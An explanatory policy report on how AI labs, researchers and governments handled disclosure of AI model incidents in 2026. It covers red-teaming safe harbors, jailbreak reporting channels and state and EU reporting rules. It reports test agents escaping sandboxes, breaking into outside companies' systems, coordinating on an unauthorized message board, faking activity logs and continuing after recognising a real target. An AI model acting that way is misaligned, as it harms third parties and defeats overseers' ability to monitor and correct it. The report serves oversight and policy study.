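The case also shows that a reporting channel can keep a flaw secret as easily as reveal it. The company that receives the report decides what to pay for it and, if the researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement, who else hears about it. To guard against this, CISA's directive lets agencies ask for a delay in disclosure but not demand silence. It also requires them to check whether anyone has already exploited a reported flaw and, where appropriate, treat it as a breach. Private companies don't have to follow the directive. Some may also be unsure when they have a breach to report, because some privacy laws don't make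 clear what counts as one, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*.

The number of people who kept Uber's secret is also discouraging. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, 31 employees besides Sullivan knew about the incident as it unfolded, including a lawyer who was managing the FTC case. If each had independently had a 10% chance of talking, the figure used for one employee in the cartel section, the chance that at least one would talk would have been 96%. Yet the breach stayed hidden for over a year. Employees don't decide independently when they share a boss and may each assume that the lawyers have dealt with the matter.

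### Safe harbors for AI researchers

AI models have flaws that ordinary security programs don't cover. A chatbot might give dangerous instructions or treat people differently by race without anyone breaking into a computer. Researchers look for such flaws by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. In early 2024, most leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, and researchers who ignored them could lose their accounts.

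*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper by 23 researchers, proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research in the public interest if they follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that research.

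The second commitment matters because a company can shut out a researcher without going to court. In a summary with the same title, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that suspensions deter honest researchers, who may need the same account for other work, more than they deter malicious users. They admit that a company can't easily tell the two groups apart, and suggest that independent third parties help review applications for research access, or at least review suspensions that seem unfair.

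The authors' main condition for the legal safe harbor was that the company should not have the only say over who had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power. A researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its opinion of their motives. (CISA's directive has a similar weakness, since each agency decides whose research was in good faith.)

Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic research on model safety. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the proposal, took the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They wrote that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

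Other researchers sought protection through copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and security researchers had already won an exemption. A petition asked for a similar exemption for research on AI bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did not grant it. The office concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from copyright law would not change. That supports the case for a technical safe harbor, because only the companies can stop suspending researchers' accounts.

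The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't fully cover AI research either. It protects people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include biased answers. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. Without further guidance, HackerOne wrote terms that companies could adopt.

HackerOne (2026) announced these terms in January as the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over authorized research, and to support the researcher if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. An adopter can't stop another company from suing, but its support would partly make up for that. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. CyberScoop named no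 company that had adopted the terms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its request for comment.

### Complaints about the labs' channels in 2026

By August 2026, people who tested AI models were complaining less about lawsuits than about what happened to their reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is about jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several labs. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in two of four leading models.

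Many labs had no proper channel for such reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, but their terms depended on the subject of the report. The table compares CISA's rules for federal agencies with the two labs' bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks and with a newer Anthropic channel for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

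| | Federal agencies under CISA's directive | OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Anthropic's hacking channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Applicants whom the lab accepts and who sign a nondisclosure agreement | Anyone, with no nondisclosure agreement |
| When they can publish | At any time, though the agency can ask for a limited delay | Only with the lab's consent | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
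| Whether they can tell other affected organizations | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Whether they are paid | Not required | Yes, for findings that qualify | No |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's openness about hacking to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of a jailbreak of this kind, so Anthropic needed to show that it could handle such reports.

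The labs have a good reason to want some secrecy about weapons, since criminals could use a jailbreak published before the lab had fixed it. But this justifies only a delay, and Anthropic's program forbids participants to discuss even resolved flaws without its consent. The rule is also dangerous when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the researcher may not be free to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the harmful details confidential and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected labs.

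Their other main complaint is that labs grade the seriousness of flaws in their own models, often by unpublished criteria. A lab that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Gleave says that labs dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings, despite its contacts inside the labs, and decide alone when to fix the flaws. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Outside experts can use a published scale to check a lab's grade, but someone still needs the right to overrule the lab.

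Labs may also ignore reports because a written record could help plaintiffs in court, the same reason some companies avoid investigating incidents. Ignoring reports is a poor defense, since an unanswered email is also a record, but opening a formal channel would create many more records.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected lab at once and set the publication date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI to the center. No single company can suppress a report sent through such a clearinghouse. Both writers would benefit from the paid, open channels they propose, and one ignored email is weak evidence about a whole industry. Their strongest evidence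 is the wording of the nondisclosure terms, which comes from the labs themselves.

### What outsiders can't test

Even with a perfect reporting channel, outsiders could report only on what they can reach. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but only people the lab chooses can test an unreleased one, and outsiders can't see how the lab's employees use it.

An outsider who finds a flaw usually can't tell whether the lab already knew about it. A more advanced internal model may have the same flaw, but the researcher has no way to check.

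Legal protection would not have helped DseWiki's moderator, who could see the agents' posts but not whose agents they were. The moderator could have learned that from OpenAI's logs, but outsiders can read such logs only if a lab gives them access, as it does with embedded evaluators, or if somebody can compel the lab to hand over the logs.

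## The incidents AI labs disclosed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI labs and a British government institute admitted that AI models had attacked real people's or companies' systems during tests. No AI regulator had promised any of them leniency, so their admissions give some idea of what organizations will disclose without such a promise. Several came forward only after someone else had, however.

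### The Hugging Face breach

The first disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected an intruder in its systems in the week of July 13 and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published its account on July 16. At that point, the company did not know whose model the agents were using.

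On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack without the safeguards it uses in public products. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives a fuller timeline. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. Agents caused an outage on July 4, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. By July 11, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the two the next day.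 OpenAI went public one day after learning that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs of trouble.

In its July announcement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not say when, or mention what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI included both details in its August account, where it also acknowledged that it already had software that monitors models' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

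OpenAI also let in reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, but it limited their work, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The review covered June 26 to July 13, a period that began a month after the first signs and ended before the agents gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the labs for future access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

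OpenAI's disclosure brought it praise and official scrutiny. Hugging Face's chief executive commended its cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records. OpenAI also paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold, which it says was costly. But it took these measures in response to the danger, and a prudent company would have taken them even if it had told nobody, so they don't count as a harmful side effect of disclosure.

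### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

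The two organizations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had noticed nothing. Without the review, the public might never have heard of these incidents, so their disclosure is the best example from 2026 of a lab reporting something the victims did not know about.

To protect the victims, Anthropic did not name them and promised to release only one transcript for now. Its report also presented the company fairly favorably. It listed several differences from OpenAI's incident and described Anthropic's own as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. All three models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But the report also included less flattering details, such as that an older model continued after recognizing that a system was real.

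The tests in question took place in an environment run by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several labs. Because of a misunderstanding, the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. The same problem turned out to lie behind incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which announced them separately over seven weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. (OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was a separate matter.)

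Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside service. Google was the last to disclose, confirming on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the break-ins (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google had known for about seven weeks. It said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with the contractor on changes to the tests.

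Hugging Face's detection of one intrusion therefore set off a chain of discoveries. It helped OpenAI identify what its models had done, OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review, and that review probably led Irregular to alert the other labs. The IRS similarly used one taxpayer's confession to investigate other clients of the same bank. Like UBS, Irregular held information about several clients with the same problem, but it told only the labs. If evaluators had been required to report serious incidents to an authority, the authority could have learned about all four labs in late July.

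The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different problem through its own monitoring when its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, AISI had deliberately given the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4 and followed up on October 23 with an analysis of why the model had behaved as it did. Unlike a lab, AISI has no customers to lose, but its disclosure also exposed the behavior of another organization's product.

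Anthropic continued its search and reported in September that a scan of 481 million transcripts had found four cases of models reaching the open internet, all in tests built by the same contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In October it reported other unintended actions by its models, including 20 incomplete visa applications. A visa office could easily mistake such an application for one that a person had abandoned, so this kind of incident may be almost impossible for anyone but the lab to recognize.

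### The wiki

OpenAI handled its agents' use of DseWiki, a German wiki, very differently from the Hugging Face breach. The agents used the site for about two months from May. In late August, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by the agents while searching the web for unauthorized AI activity, and they shared their findings with Reuters. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site. They took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down.

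After the story appeared on September 4, OpenAI said the industry lacked a standard for reporting such behavior. On September 16 it published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The list of 19 incidents it had published by mid-October therefore began with a case that outsiders had exposed.

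The table compares the main disclosures.

| Incident | When it happened | What led to disclosure | When the public learned | How long the discloser had known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | The victim's detection, then OpenAI's own alert | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | 1 day after making the connection, about 8 weeks after the first signs |
| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April | A rival's disclosure, then an internal review | July 30 | 6 days |
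| AISI's test of an Anthropic model | July | AISI's own monitoring | August 4 | 7 days |
| Meta's model at an outside service | May | Probably the contractor's notice | August | At most about 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki | From May | Outside researchers and the press | September 4 | Weeks, according to Reuters' sources |
| Google's model at three companies | May | The press | September 18 | About 7 weeks |

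### What the state laws cover

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
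2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

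The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories don't apply. The fourth is harder to judge because it has several conditions, and a lab has to report an incident only if the incident meets all of them.

The first part is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

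The exception for evaluations probably doesn't excuse the incident either. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but it had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the exception is worded more narrowly than that.

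Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking abilities make an agent's actions more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and the breach fell far short of causing mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss of control possible.

California reached its conclusion before much of this evidence was public. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His view was reasonable given what was known then, but the August 26 reports make it more debatable. The catastrophic risk requirement could still justify it.

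California also gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, so its deadline would have been August 4, but it did not publish its full analysis until August 26. Under the definition, a developer may have to decide whether a model deceived it before it has finished investigating what the model did. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require a company to have this information before filing a report, because reports are supposed to produce it.

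They would instead require reports of events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, dangerous new abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later, much as it would with a marker in a cartel case.

The public would have learned little even from a mandatory report. The California law exempts incident reports from public records requests, though the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets, and the state's first summary report is not due until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). The state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short description, according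 to Arnold and Llerena. OpenAI's voluntary account of August 26 was far more detailed than that.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to O'Melveny. New York's law takes effect a year later, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Arnold and Llerena expected the EU to begin enforcing its rules well before most US laws of this kind took effect.

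Other US laws apply only to particular kinds of incident. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule applies to Google and Meta, but a few intrusions during testing are unlikely to matter much to investors in companies that large. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A lab that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there was no breach and no victim.

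### The European duty

The EU's AI Act covers more incidents and has much larger penalties. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. Companies have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

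Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times California's penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also fine companies for supplying incomplete information. It added 38 people to the AI Office to enforce the act, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

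The European rules still have two gaps. Misbehavior that causes no concrete harm doesn't clearly start any of the code's deadlines, and the DseWiki incident may be an example. The duty also begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. They therefore share some of the state laws' problems with near misses and internal models.

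OpenAI nevertheless reported the wiki incident to the Commission, which has not said when. If OpenAI filed the report before the Reuters story, it told a regulator about an incident it was keeping from the public, but if it filed afterwards, the report added little to what outsiders had already found. The Commission also didn't say which rule the report was meant to satisfy, so it is unclear whether OpenAI believed it had to file.

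OpenAI and Anthropic may also have told the Commission about their July incidents before the public heard of them. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said so on July 31. The only available copy of that article is on an anonymous mirror site, so the remark calls for some caution. If the remark is accurate, the companies gave notice days before the Commission gained the power to fine them.

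US legislators had less success getting answers. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. His complaint led Alex Bores, a New York legislator, to ask whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory reporting. The European report is undated, so it can't settle the first question, but a regulator that can fine a company is harder to ignore than a letter from two members of Congress.

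### Did disclosure work without leniency?

On an optimistic reading, 2026 showed that labs will disclose serious incidents without any promise of lighter treatment. OpenAI identified itself a day after connecting its models to Hugging Face. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had complained about and published them within a week. Both gave other labs useful information about how their tests could go wrong.

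More pessimistically, the public may have learned mainly about incidents that victims, researchers or journalists had already found, plus a few that conscientious people chose to reveal. Hugging Face spoke publicly before OpenAI did, Reuters published the wiki story before OpenAI confirmed it, and Google waited for the Wall Street Journal.

The inequality from the first section helps to compare OpenAI's two cases. If the law imposes no fine for staying silent, both s and f are zero, and a company that wants to lose as little as possible discloses when

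c < pk

A company discloses when the collateral cost of coming forward is less than the collateral cost of being caught multiplied by the probability of being caught. Suppose disclosing would cost $30 million in lost business and being caught would cost $50 million. The company then discloses only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 60%.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had good reason to expect detection, because Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents, had hired forensic specialists and had gone to law enforcement. The wiki's moderator had not traced the agents to anyone. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in a day but kept quiet about the wiki incident for weeks, as the inequality predicts.

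The two incidents differed in more than detection. The breach compromised another company's systems, while the wiki incident did no measurable harm. OpenAI also says it regarded the wiki incident as another example of a kind of misbehavior it had already disclosed. It may simply have thought the wiki incident was less important.

Anthropic's July report is the strongest evidence for the optimistic reading. The company could have chosen not to search its old tests, and it began before anyone suspected a problem, so fear of detection is a weak explanation. But OpenAI's admission had made it easier to be honest. No lab wants to disclose first. Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to do so, and Anthropic could then present its own incidents as milder. Anthropic's motives may still have been sincere, but it might have found it harder to publish in April, when no rival had admitted anything similar.

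Google's delay counts against the idea that one lab's honesty will soon spread to the rest. Two competitors had disclosed similar incidents and survived by the time Google's contractor notified it, or within days of that. Google still said nothing in public about Gemini's behavior for seven weeks. It may have considered the matter closed once it had contacted the affected companies, which is arguably defensible because it had no duty to tell the public.

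The pessimistic reading therefore explains more of the timing, but the optimistic reading better explains why Anthropic looked at all. Neither suggests that waiving penalties for AI reporting violations would have made much difference in the United States, where the labs faced few or no such penalties. A waiver could matter more in Europe now that the Commission can impose fines.

Leniency could also matter if prosecutors treated a breach as a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Merken and Scarcella write that prosecutors could argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI to commit a crime. The Justice Department's self-disclosure policy would then give the company a reason to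 confess quickly. But Hugging Face had already reported this intrusion, so OpenAI could only add who was responsible.

Labs may also become less willing to disclose incidents if candid labs attract the most trouble. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. In August OpenAI was dealing with state officials and angry members of Congress over an incident it had helped to explain, while hardly anyone was asking about Gemini. A duty to disclose that applied to every lab would reduce this disadvantage, as would the shared reporting schemes that the White House and the industry proposed later in the year.

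### Why nobody knows how much is still hidden

In July KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs could have had incidents despite their silence. At least Google and Meta already had, though they may not have been hiding anything, because Irregular didn't notify the labs until late July. An outsider can't tell whether a silent lab has had no incidents, has failed to notice them or has decided not to publish them.

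OpenAI's list of disclosed incidents grew quickly after September, but the growth alone doesn't show why. The company's models could have been behaving worse, its staff could have been searching harder, or it could have been publishing more of what it found. A rise in pilots' reports to NASA is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is more informative because it is clear how much material the company searched. The scan found four cases, which suggests that models very rarely reach the open internet by mistake. But the number of cases it missed depends on how good the search was. If the search caught 80% of cases, there were about five in total and one remains hidden. If it caught only 10%, there were about 40 and 36 remain hidden. The scan also doesn't cover other labs, whose tests and monitoring may be different.

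Biologists count animals they can't see all at once by carrying out two separate searches and checking how many animals turn up in both. This method could be adapted to AI incidents. Suppose a lab finds 20 incidents in its own logs, outsiders independently find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The lab has then found half of the outsiders' incidents. If its search is equally good at finding the incidents the outsiders missed, it has found half of all incidents, so there are about 40. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about 15 that nobody has found.

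The incidents of 2026 don't allow this calculation. Outsiders can find only those that leave public traces or harm somebody, while near misses inside a lab may appear only in its logs. The searches also influenced each other. Anthropic looked for unintended internet access because OpenAI had just reported it. When both sides look for the same kind of incident, their lists overlap more, which makes the estimate of hidden incidents too low. The labs also publish fewer incidents than their staff know about. To make even a rough estimate, an independent body would need to see each lab's unpublished incidents and know how the lab searched for them.

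## Two reporting schemes proposed in 2026: the industry exchange and the US safe harbor

After the incidents of July 2026, technology companies and the White House each proposed a way to encourage reporting. The companies' proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), sets detailed reporting duties for its members but gives them no legal protection for reporting. The White House offered legal protection, mainly for companies attacked by hackers, and left federal agencies to decide what that protection would be.

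### What members of the exchange would report

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published SAFE as a draft for comment on August 4. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies wrote it, according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed a week earlier and already had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

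Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three kinds of incident that members would have to report. They are incidents in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an event could be reportable even if nobody meant any harm. A company would also have to report an incident in which its model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic had pointed to such a belief less than a week earlier, when it described its own three incidents.

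The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

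These deadlines could have brought Gemini's break-ins to light sooner. Google learned of them in late July, and the public found out on September 18. If Google had been a member, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report in early August and publish a preliminary one by about the end of that month. However, the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that wanted to stay quiet could probably find such a constraint to cite.

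Some other incidents of 2026 fit the draft less well. If DseWiki let anyone edit its pages, as most wikis do, it is debatable whether OpenAI's agents used it without authorization. When agents take over part of their own developer's network, as OpenAI's did in July, they don't touch anyone else's system, so the takeover would count as a near miss at most unless it breached confidential information. The draft doesn't cover an undeclared capability that has not yet led to an incident.

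Members would also have to preserve as evidence the prompts, a record of the agent's steps and the tools it used, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder in his comparison is the harness, the software around a model that lets it act and can monitor everything it does.

### How SAFE differs from NASA's system

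SAFE has less in common with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System than the Linux Foundation and Boitano suggest by naming it as a model.

| | NASA's system | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots | Organizations that join |
| Whether they have to | No | Yes, once they join |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | The exchange, with neutral governance but no independent holder yet |
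| What the reporter gets | A waiver of FAA penalties for inadvertent violations | Confidentiality, but no immunity |
| What evidence the reporter provides | Mainly a written account | A report, backed by preserved technical records |
| What becomes public | Selected reports without names, plus a newsletter | The company's preliminary report and SAFE's recommendations |
| What the regulator can do | It may not use the report against the reporter | It keeps all its legal powers |

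Critics mention the absence of immunity more than any other difference. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." It argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the evidence a company preserves for SAFE.

This risk is real, but TinyFish probably overstates how much SAFE would add to it. Labs already keep detailed logs, and a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. SAFE would add a report, written within days, that a plaintiff could use to work out which logs to ask for.

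Copying NASA's immunity would not solve the problem either, because the FAA's waiver excludes crimes and accidents. Unauthorized access to another company's computers may well be a crime, and a breach of confidential data is closer to an accident than to a near miss. Such a copy would therefore cover the near misses that SAFE collects but not most of the incidents on its main list.

The flight recorder comparison has a similar flaw. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, not in NASA's confidential system, and the NTSB has legal power to obtain them. SAFE would have to rely on its members to hand theirs over.

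In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, worries more about who runs the exchange. He once flew into the edge of restricted airspace and reported himself to NASA because it had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE has no such public body and would admit governments and standards organizations only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina found no role for any international institution. He compares SAFE to the management of internet addresses, which the US government began to hand to the private sector in 1998. By his account, that arrangement took roughly 20 years to gain international legitimacy.

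Accascina would keep reports confidential and make their lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that somebody else can review. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication is safe. Jailbreak researchers have much the same dispute with the labs.

In a comment under Accascina's article, Justin Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see planes whether or not pilots report anything, while the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. He asks what SAFE can offer without that kind of leverage. Accascina replies that it would at least provide "a common system of record".

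SAFE may have more leverage than either of them suggests, because many of its members either are likely victims of AI agents or protect likely victims. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and CrowdStrike investigates break-ins professionally. If several members reported intrusions with the same unusual features, the exchange might be able to trace them to one lab, even one that had never joined. That would make detection more likely for every lab, though only for incidents that leave traces outside the lab.

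### Which labs have joined

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, according to SiliconANGLE. They are three of the four labs whose models broke into outside systems in 2026. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that the proposal had met "very little pushback." But Nvidia helped write it, and many other members, including Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, are more likely to suffer an AI incident than to cause one.

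A lab has good reason to hesitate before joining the exchange, because it would have to report incidents within four business days and would get no immunity, while a rival that stayed out could keep quiet. The companies that expect the fewest embarrassing incidents have the least to lose by joining. The exchange could therefore collect many reports from victims but few from the labs that hold the logs needed to explain what happened.

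In a separate plan, the three labs hope to launch a standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body also collected incident reports, the labs' accounts would be held separately from the victims'.

SAFE is still a proposal, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents it as a current request for comments. The alliance has not decided who will hold the reports. That decision will probably affect labs' willingness to join more than the exact deadlines will, because a lab is unlikely to send its logs to an exchange that its competitors or suppliers control.

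### What the White House asked of the labs

The White House launched an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October 2026. The task force is meant to implement an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

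At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

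A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Without a statute or regulation behind the demand, a lab that ignored it would risk the administration's displeasure but no fixed penalty. That risk may still matter to companies that want government contracts and favorable policies. But a lab can't predict how much that displeasure would hurt it, and a government that relies on displeasure to enforce its demands may treat its friends and critics differently.

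On November 12, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. The task force also urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

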